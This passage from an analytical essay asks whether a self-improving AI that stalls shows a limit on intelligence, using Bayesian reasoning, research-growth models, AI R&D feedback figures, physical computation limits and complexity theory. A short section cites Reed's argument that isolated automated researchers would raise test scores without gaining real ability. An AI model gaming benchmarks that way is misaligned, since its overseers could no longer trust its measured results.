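Estimating the bias of a coin illustrates the data limit. After 100 tosses of a nearly fair coin, the typical error in the estimated chance of heads is about five percentage points. Even a perfect reasoner cannot remove that error by thinking for longer, but after 10,000 tosses it falls to about half a point.

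Benthall is right that a system cannot make up for missing data by rewriting itself. But he also notes that its supply of hardware and data depends on its surroundings. The coin's owner can toss it again, and engineers can buy faster processors, build new instruments or try a program with different starting assumptions. So people may be able to make progress where a system acting alone would stop. Rising costs for data and hardware could slow them down, but Benthall does not show that these costs would ever stop them. He does not claim to have a decisive argument even against an intelligence explosion.

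His argument does help explain why self-improving programs stall so often. We should expect a program with fixed hardware, a fixed model and no new data to run out of improvements, whether or not people could build something better.

### How far a plateau should change one's mind

Bayes' rule also gives a way to weigh a plateau as evidence. Suppose that, before M tries to improve itself, someone thinks there is a 10% chance of a ceiling near M's level that people could not pass either. If there is such a ceiling, M is certain to reach a plateau. How much a plateau should raise the 10% depends on how likely M would be to reach one without such a ceiling.

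In 1,000 hypothetical cases like this, 100 have a ceiling, and all 100 machines stop improving. The other 900 have no ceiling, but if a plateau is 90% likely anyway, 810 of those machines also stop. Only 100 of the 910 machines that stop have reached a ceiling, so a plateau raises the probability of a ceiling from 10% to about 11%. If a plateau is only 20% likely without a ceiling, 180 of the 900 stop, and the probability rises to 100 out of 280, or about 36%.

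| Chance of a plateau without a ceiling | Probability of a ceiling after a plateau |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 11% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 5% | 69% |

The coding agents belong near the top of the table. They had frozen models, a limited set of problems and budgets of days or weeks, so most of them would have stopped improving even without a ceiling. A machine that could retrain itself, run experiments, buy hardware and try many kinds of search would belong further down, because few ordinary causes could explain its failure.

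Researchers can also move down the table by trying to restart a machine that has stopped improving. Suppose the plateau has raised the probability of a ceiling to 11%, and that without a ceiling a new search method would have a 70% chance of failing to help. If it fails, the probability of a ceiling rises to 15%. If better feedback also fails, and had a 60% chance of failing without a ceiling, the probability rises to 23%. A new model and far more hardware might then have only a 20% chance of failing without a ceiling. If they fail too, the probability reaches about 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a plateau that survives serious attempts to end it is much better evidence of a ceiling than the plateau alone.

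Zhang and colleagues argue that current systems stall so regularly that they must be below a fundamental threshold. But if ten systems all stall because their models are frozen, the tenth adds almost nothing to the first. If the probability of a ceiling starts at 10%, and each system has a 90% chance of stalling even without one, ten independent stalls would raise that probability to 24%. If one shared cause explains all ten, it should stay at about 11%, the level after the first stall. And if engineers then install a newer model and the machine builds something better, there was no ceiling at that level, however many earlier runs stopped there.

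## Superintelligence without self-improvement

Even if self-improving machines reached a plateau and every attempt to end it failed, that would not by itself show that humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence, because some routes don't require a machine to design anything. People could do the research themselves with more computing power and data, search blindly through large numbers of designs, copy the brain, enhance human biology, or combine people and machines in larger organizations. The plateau would rule out one of these routes only if whatever stopped the machines would also stop the people taking that route.

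### Programs that outplay their makers

All these routes require a maker to build a machine more able than the maker. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, showed in the 1950s that this is possible in checkers. His program scored each position by adding up features such as control of the centre, each multiplied by a weight. It then looked several moves ahead, and if the position turned out better or worse than its score suggested, it adjusted the weights. It practised by playing against another version of itself. Samuel reported in 1959 that after eight to ten hours of play, a program could play better than the person who wrote it. He had supplied the rules, a goal and an incomplete list of features, but he did not know the right weights.

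Experts could still beat Samuel's program. In 2017, Google's DeepMind laboratory introduced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned by playing millions of games against itself. It became better than the best existing programs, which were already stronger than any human. Its engineers could not have taught it to play that well, because no person knew how.

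Both programs improved with practice, but neither could design a program, so neither could build a better machine. People later built one, at least in Samuel's case. In 2007 a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw, and the team's program, Chinook, cannot lose.

These cases refute the general rule that a product cannot surpass its maker, but they are a long way from superintelligence. Running a company or planning medical research does not give quick, reliable results the way a game does. The programs surpassed people at only a few games, whereas a superintelligence has to surpass them in virtually every domain.

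### Evolution and blind search

Evolution produced general minds without a designer. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit the differences. This process works without understanding because selection keeps partial successes. Suppose a lock has ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9. A thief who learns nothing until the lock opens may have to try all ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it is right, 100 tries are enough, even if the thief doesn't know how the lock works.

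Evolution has no intelligence, yet it produced human intelligence, so a builder can produce something more intelligent than itself. People can run the same kind of search on computers with genetic algorithms. They need a test that rewards partial success, but they do not need to understand the designs. If M stalled because its search got stuck, a search with different starting points may still succeed. M's plateau would rule out this route only if no better design existed, or if selection could not reach one with the computing power people can ever obtain.

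Evolution is weaker evidence about how much computing power a search for intelligence needs, since it had a whole planet and billions of years. Anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, so we would see one success even if evolution fails almost everywhere. Evolution also has not yet produced anything more intelligent than humans.

### Copying and enhancing the brain

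To emulate a brain, engineers would have to scan it finely enough to record its cells and their connections, model how the cells behave, and run the model on a computer. M's failure as a designer would not prevent this, because the design comes from biology. But an emulation would at first be only as intelligent as the person scanned. Bostrom suggested that its makers could then simplify the model so that it ran faster, or emulate many different people. Thorstad accepts that early improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to think they would continue until they reached superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom himself expected diminishing returns soon after the first emulation.

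Biological enhancement does not involve M. Bostrom estimated that if parents could identify the genes that affect intelligence, choosing the better of two embryos would add about 4 IQ points, and choosing the best of 1,000 would add about 24. So 500 times as many embryos would give about six times the gain. Repeating the selection over many generations could add much more, but each generation takes decades to grow up.

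Neither route looks unbounded by itself, since a brain has to fit in a skull and a copied brain has the same basic design as the original. The routes matter mainly because a generation of unusually able people, or a thousand fast emulations of good engineers, could work on machines that M could not design.

### Organizations of people and machines

A larger organization can also do what none of its members can. In the essay Vinding quotes, Naam argues that people who collaborate using software and vast online records already form greater-than-human intelligences. Vinding adds that programs already make calculations that no human could, and that engineers in virtually every field depend on them to design new tools.

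This does not quite make such organizations superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. A chip company designs processors that no individual could, but it may be no better than one person at understanding a joke. Organizations could still improve this way after M fails to build a better machine, because people could keep using M while replacing their other tools. M's failure would matter only if it showed that no combination of people and tools could do better.

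Vinding doubts that improvement of this kind will suddenly take off. He thinks extra software agents would soon run short of hardware and energy, so the question becomes whether the whole economy can grow explosively. He accepts that its growth rate has risen sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason for scepticism.

### Human research with more computing power and data

Human research produced today's AI systems. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, attribute its progress to two sources, more computing power (with more data) and better software. GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, but it could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. Better software lets researchers reach the same performance with less computation. By one estimate they cite, the computation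 needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months.

Such gains are not guaranteed. Eth and Davidson also cite a survey of algorithms, not just those used in AI, in which nearly half of the types had seen almost no gain in efficiency on large problems over several decades.

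A shortage of computing power can stop a machine's ability from growing even if its software keeps improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) illustrates this with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the software and T the computing power used for training, and suppose that ability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, ability cannot exceed 100, however good the software becomes. If the machine's owners doubled T to 20, the limit would rise to 400, and software improvements that had made no difference before might help.

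People have made this kind of progress mostly by themselves in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements made the training 33 times as fast, an average gain of about 4% each, and that AI agents had made only small contributions. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated from interviews that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

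Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. A person with a ladder can keep picking after the robot has taken every apple it can reach, so the comparison counts against the inference that if a machine cannot build a better machine, humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence.

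### Research that slows but never stops

A defender of the inference could reply that the apples get higher for everyone, so people will eventually stall too. Economists have a standard model of research that makes it possible to examine this reply. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = S^λ · A^φ

Here A is the level reached, such as the quality of AI software, S is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast the level rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is less than 1, they get in each other's way. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries speed up later ones, and if it is negative, earlier discoveries slow later ones down.

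Suppose that effort stays at S = 1, that φ = −1, and that the level starts at 1. Progress then happens at a speed of 1/A, so by the time the level has doubled, the speed has halved. Under this rule A² rises by exactly 2 in each unit of time, which gives

A = √(1 + 2t)

The level reaches 3 at t = 4, 5 at t = 12 and 7 at t = 24. The first two points take 4 units of time, the next two 8, and the two after that 12. The level rises more and more slowly, but it has no upper limit. Reaching level N takes (N² − 1)/2 units, or about 5,000 for level 100 and about 500,000 for level 1,000.

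So returns can diminish forever without limiting what people can reach. The formula also does not specify who does the research, so people could supply all of S without any machine ever improving itself.

People do have to keep supplying effort. If effort halved in every unit of time and λ were 1, the level would approach 1.97 and never reach 2. Progress would stall because people reduced their effort too quickly, even though more discoveries remained possible.

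The formula also assumes that no ceiling exists, so it cannot prove that there is none. Multiplying the right-hand side by (1 − A/10) adds a ceiling at 10. The level then takes about 50 units of time to reach 7, instead of 24, and never reaches 10. With a ceiling at 1,000, it reaches 7 at about t = 24.1, almost exactly when it would with no ceiling. Early progress is therefore very weak evidence for or against a distant ceiling.

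### When feedback causes an explosion

So far effort has stayed constant. If AI does some of the research, a higher level of AI also means more effort, and A feeds back into S. The table keeps λ = 1 and φ = −1, and changes only how strongly effort depends on the level:

| Research effort | Level at t = 0.5 | Level at t = 0.9 | Level at t = 4 | Level at t = 24 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| S = 1 (no feedback) | 1.41 | 1.67 | 3 | 7 |
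| S = A | 1.5 | 1.9 | 5 | 25 |
| S = A² | 1.65 | 2.46 | 54.6 | 26 billion |
| S = A³ | 2 | 10 | None | None |

When effort equals A, the feedback cancels the growing difficulty, and progress is linear. When effort equals A², growth is exponential. When it equals A³, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which passes every finite level before t = 1 and cannot be continued beyond that time. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. A real system could follow this curve for a while, but not all the way.

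In general, if S = A^k, an explosion requires λk + φ to be greater than 1, which means the feedback must be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Diminishing returns alone do not rule out an explosion, since φ is −1 in every row of the table, including those with an explosion. The absence of an explosion is not evidence of a bound, because the level still passes 7, 70 and 700 without enough feedback, but later.

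Economists summarize the two exponents in one number, the returns to research effort, which equals λ/(1 − φ) (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024). In steady growth, this number is the growth rate of the level divided by the growth rate of effort. According to *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found returns of about 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and computer chess. At that value, software would improve by 12.5% a year if effort grew by 10% a year.

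A figure above 1 would be enough for an explosion on fixed hardware if AI did all the research and each doubling in the quality of its software doubled the research it could do. Eth and Davidson think the figure for AI software is probably above 1. The two main obstacles they identify are the limited number of experiments that fixed hardware can run and the months it takes to train each new model, but they consider it plausible that better algorithms could reduce both.

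*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop through the economy, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. These are predictions from models that assume there is room to keep improving.

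### Thorstad's case for slow growth

Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, is unlikely. He considers the hypothesis an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

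Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Developed countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

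He adds that this is a feature of the problems, not the researchers, so replacing people with machines does not make good ideas more plentiful. This is the best support his paper gives for the inference. If M stalled because good ideas had become scarce, its makers would face the same scarcity. However, research in his examples became more expensive but did not stop. Companies still found new drugs, and crop yields still grew.

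He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm but not the remaining tenth, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar problem in AI research. Suppose that overall efficiency A depends on two parts, with 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂, and that AI can improve only A₂. If A₁ is 10, raising A₂ from 10 to 90 increases A from 5 to 9. Raising A₂ to 990 increases A only to 9.9, and no further improvement in A₂ can bring A to 10. The AI would make rapid progress and then stall, but researchers who knew how to improve A₁ could raise A past 10.

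The limits he finds in physics would affect everyone. Engineers have made transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if they draw too much power. Making computers faster also doesn't make them proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that on tasks from Go to weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains.

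Thorstad gives good reasons not to assume that a growth curve will keep accelerating. One well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite world population by 2026. But the inference holds only if growth stops, not if it just slows down. He calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That would still lead to something far beyond any human, though it would not be an explosion.

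### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now. They ask whether AI progress would speed up even if laboratories added no more human researchers or computing power for training. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. They calculate that progress would speed up only if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

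The 15% comes from following an improvement around the loop. On their figures, making AI software 1% more efficient raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, the 0.065-point gain adds about 1% to research effort. That eventually makes the software about another 1% more efficient, so the loop just sustains itself.

The actual productivity gain appears to be about 9% per point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. A gain of 15% per point would have made them about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also expect the gain per point to keep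 rising. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The index has kept rising, even though the feedback is apparently too weak to sustain an acceleration, because people keep adding computing power and staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that leading laboratories have recently doubled or tripled their staff each year. They describe growth below the threshold as "fizzling out", but this includes the square-root curve, which never stops rising.

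The laboratories themselves report that AI is doing a growing part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes employees who wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later had agents write entire files. Before the company previewed its coding agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude wrote less than 5% of its code, compared with 80% by 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite several other figures from the companies:

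- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In April 2026, an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models.
- The share of OpenAI's research computing power that went to running coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

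An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

All these figures are self-reported, and most measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it speeds up research. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and a laboratory can spend 100 times as much on agents without learning 100 times as much. The comparison of research decisions comes closer to measuring research progress, but it covers only one part of the work. The figures suggest that the loop is getting stronger but still depends on people.

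### Whether automating AI research would be enough

Even a machine that could do all of AI research might not become a superintelligence by itself. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the economy, would not quickly become good at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The researchers would keep raising their test scores without gaining the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

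Reed's main premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programmers have left enormous records of their work online, so a model can learn from the work itself. But for most jobs, the available text only describes the work. Training a model on that text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed argues that learning more from each example would not help much, because for many tasks no relevant examples exist.

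He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. The researchers could not tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar task was accurate. In markets, some of the information does not exist until people respond to a product. Even in programming, automatic tests can mislead. Reed reports that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

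One reply is that the researchers could invent a method for learning quickly on the job, and acquire other skills after leaving the data centre. Reed answers that the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which methods worked. Cunningham and colleagues take a middle position. They think that narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, may well accelerate before broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. But they allow that a system built to score well on benchmarks might discover a much more efficient way to learn, which would then spread to everything else.

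Reed admits that parts of his case are guesswork, and he may underestimate how much skill carries over from one task to another. He does not think superintelligence is impossible, but he expects it to depend on the slow and expensive work of using AI throughout the economy and learning from the results. If he is right, a machine that stayed in its data centre might never build a better one, but a company could train a successor using what it learned from putting the machine to work in hospitals and factories.

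## What the word "unbounded" adds

Success on any of these routes would produce a superintelligence, though not necessarily an unbounded one. A machine might be as far beyond people as people are beyond mice and still be the most capable machine anyone will ever build. "Humans could never create an unbounded superintelligence" is therefore a much weaker conclusion than "humans could never create a superintelligence". The weaker conclusion would be true even if people built a superintelligence next year, as long as its successors eventually reached a ceiling, like the chain of machines that approaches twice the human level.

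Physics may be enough to establish the weaker conclusion:

1. People and their machines can only ever use a finite amount of matter and energy, in a finite space.
2. A finite amount of matter and energy in a finite space has only finitely many distinguishable states.
3. People and their machines can therefore build only finitely many different machines.
4. One of these has the highest ability, or several tie, and nothing anyone builds can surpass it.

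A memory of three bits can hold only eight different programs, so one of the eight must be the best for a computer with that memory. A memory of n bits can hold 2ⁿ programs, which is still a finite number, so one of those must be the best too. This is true even on Alexander's scale of ordinals, which has no top, because finitely many machines can occupy only finitely many places on it.

None of the premises is about M or self-improvement, so anyone who accepts them should accept the conclusion whether M fails or succeeds. The premise most open to doubt is that the supply of matter and energy is finite. Yampolskiy treats the matter available in the universe as a definite upper limit on intelligence, but whether there is such a limit depends on cosmology. If usable energy never ran out, a line of machines could keep growing.

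### Physical limits on computation

In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann proposed a limit on how fast matter can process information. The limit is the matter's energy, E = mc², divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. Critics objected that he had misread the relation between energy and time in quantum mechanics.

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, based a similar limit on a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. To perform a logical operation, a computer has to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. The theorem states that a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to do this, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The maximum speed is therefore

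operations per second = 2E/πħ

A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a computer made from it can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, exactly four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each processor then has less energy and runs more slowly. If the computer occupies one litre, it can store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

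Lloyd does not guarantee that anyone will reach these limits. To reach them, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. For a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, he estimates about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The true maximum may also be lower than he calculated. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits for his one-litre computer that are a thousand times tighter for parallel computation and a billion times tighter for serial computation.

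Rolf Landauer found that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer running on one watt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second. But in 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase no information and in principle need not release any heat. In practice computers make errors, and correcting them means erasing bits.

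Limits per kilogram or per watt bound a line of machines that keeps getting bigger only if the supply of matter or power is finite. These limits do show that exponential growth cannot last very long. If a one-kilogram computer started at 10¹⁵ operations per second and its successors doubled that speed every year without gaining mass, they would reach Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter in 83 years and his absolute limit in 119.

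### How far the brain is from the limit

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. One of his checks uses Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

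| Computer | Operations per second | Multiple of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Fugaku, a leading supercomputer in 2020 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 400 |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| One kilogram at the absolute limit (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10³⁵ |

The figures are not quite comparable, because Carlsmith counts arithmetic operations on numbers with many digits, and each such operation consists of many of the simple logical operations that Lloyd counts. But even if each of Carlsmith's operations takes 100,000 of Lloyd's, and the brain needs 10²¹ of Carlsmith's per second, a kilogram of ordinary matter could still, in principle, do 100 trillion times as much computation as a brain.

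Such a computer would not necessarily be 100 trillion times as intelligent. By Carlsmith's estimate, Fugaku was already fast enough for 400 brains in 2020, but nobody had software that would make it as capable as one. A computer also needs enough memory and must move information to the right place in time. Lloyd points out that a computer storing 10²³ bits would take thousands of years to read its whole memory at 10¹² bits per second. And as with the two Fibonacci programs, a poor method can waste almost any amount of speed. The physical limits leave enormous room above the brain, but they do not show how much of it better software could use.

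### Problems that run out and problems that don't

The problems themselves can also limit ability. Schaeffer's team solved checkers, so no player can do better than draw against their program. Yampolskiy cites checkers as a task on which no further improvement is possible. This is true against a perfect opponent, although a player that set better traps could still beat people more often. Against either kind of opponent, a superintelligence would be no better than the existing program at avoiding defeat.

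Some problems, such as the halting problem, are undecidable, which means they have no general solution. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, argued that no growth in performance can change this. Yampolskiy agreed, but answered that a system does not have to solve such problems to be superintelligent. People can't solve them either, so these problems don't limit how far a machine can surpass people.

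Other problems are solvable in principle but may take too long. Suppose a courier has 200 parcels and wants to know whether some of them together weigh exactly one tonne. Each parcel is either in the group or out of it, so there are 2²⁰⁰ possible groups. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at its absolute limit and checking one group per operation, would need about 94 years to try them all. For 300 parcels it would need about 10³² years. A computer with 10¹⁵ operations per second could handle 81 parcels in 94 years, so a computer 5 × 10³⁵ times as fast can handle only 119 more in the same time.

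There are better methods than trying every group, but nobody knows one that is fast in all cases. Complexity theory, the study of the resources needed to solve computational problems (Aaronson, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*), gives a precise way to ask whether one exists. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check that quickly. The courier's problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. Computational Complexity's *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025) calls the question the most important in theoretical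 computer science, and the blog's author receives about one attempted proof a month.

Even if designing machines is this hard, progress could slow without stopping, as on the square-root curve. In an example in a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence after time T then grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly.

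In mathematics, unlike checkers, harder problems never run out. Suppose a formula could take any statement and give a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. A program could then test whether the statement was provable by checking every possible proof up to that length. Turing's work implies that no program can do this for all statements of arithmetic, so no such formula exists. Some short theorems must therefore have only enormously long proofs, and any mathematician with fixed time and memory will find some proofs too long to work through. If mathematical ability has a ceiling, it therefore comes from the mathematician's resources.

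"Unbounded" could therefore mean, at most, that ability keeps rising only in domains that leave room for improvement, such as mathematics.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a theoretical upper limit on intelligence in 2000, an idealized agent called AIXI. It receives observations and rewards from its environment, and it chooses each action as follows:

1. It considers every program that could have produced all its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took.
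2. It gives each program a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is the program's length in bits, so shorter explanations count for more.
3. It uses the weighted programs to predict the total future reward from every possible course of action.
4. It takes the first action of the best course, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose only two programs fit, one 20 bits long and the other 23. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If action A earns 1 point under the shorter program and nothing under the longer, its expected reward is 8/9. If action B earns nothing under the shorter and 10 points under the longer, its expected reward is 10/9, so AIXI chooses B.

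Nobody can build AIXI, because its first step requires determining whether a program that has not yet produced any output ever will. No computer can do this for every program, since that would require solving the halting problem. A computer can only approximate AIXI, by limiting the length and running time of the programs it runs.

In 2007 Hutter and Shane Legg proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. They capped the total reward in each environment, so the measure has a maximum, which AIXI achieves by design. On this scale nothing can be unboundedly intelligent, although a series of machines could keep getting closer to AIXI's score forever. The result depends on the choice of scale and on the programming language used to measure simplicity. It shows that "intelligence has an upper limit" can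 be true by definition, without any evidence about what people or machines can build.

### McDermott's theorem

McDermott (2012) used complexity theory to argue against Chalmers's idea of an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. In *Theorem (informal statement)*, McDermott claimed that no such methods exist unless P = NP.

He interpreted an extendible method as one that produces a series of programs, each of which can quickly solve every problem in an NP-complete class up to a certain size. This size grows as the series goes on. If the method also produces the programs quickly, anyone with a large problem could run it until it produced a program that handled problems of that size, then use that program. This would be a fast general method for an NP-complete problem, so P would equal NP.

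Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon agreed that P probably does not equal NP, but replied that McDermott had set the wrong standard. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, who cannot quickly solve every NP-complete problem either. Suppose human planners find delivery routes 10% longer than the shortest, while a machine finds routes only 1% longer. The machine is much better than the planners even if neither can find the shortest route. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted this reply.

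The reply removes the theorem as an objection to superintelligence, but it does not show that any known method extends far enough. McDermott had also argued that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that he needed only a small extension, from human-level AI to something slightly better. He did not expect one method to lead all the way to superintelligence, because more intelligent systems would probably find new methods. This answer again depends on the proportionality thesis, and he admitted that he had no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible.

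He also answered those who think human algorithms are already close to the best possible. A being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would, he argued, be far beyond us even if it used no better methods. On Carlsmith's estimate, running 500 brains at that speed would take about 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second. Even if each of those operations takes 100,000 of Lloyd's, that is less than a billionth of Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter. Physics does not rule out thinking that fast, though a real project would still have to wait for experiments.

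### Whether a bounded superintelligence would be enough

Most people who expect a superintelligence do not need it to be unbounded, so a bound would count only against those who expect improvement to continue forever. The definitions of Good, Bostrom and Chalmers all require a superintelligence to be far more intelligent than people, but none requires it to keep improving forever. Yudkowsky, in *New report*, describes Good's thesis as the claim that improvement could continue "enough to vastly exceed human intelligence". *Rebooting the singularity*, a recent defence of the singularity hypothesis, defines it as a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Chalmers opens his 2010 article with an explosion to "ever-greater levels of intelligence", but his argument requires only finitely many steps.

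A limit on how intelligent machines can become should not reassure people who fear a superintelligence. Chess is a finite game, so there is a perfect way to play it and ability at it has a ceiling. A person still loses to a modern chess program because the program is much better, and would lose even if the program could never improve again. In the same way, the danger from a superintelligence would depend on its goals and how far its abilities exceeded ours. Yampolskiy similarly argues that physical limits may be so far away that we would never notice them during an intelligence explosion.

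The height of the ceiling would matter a lot. If no machine could be more than slightly better than the best human experts, people working together might still keep control of such machines, but many of the hopes for superintelligence would fail. A ceiling might also let competitors catch up, since the leading machine would improve more slowly as it approached the limit. However, we could know that a ceiling exists without knowing whether it is just above the human level or trillions of times higher.
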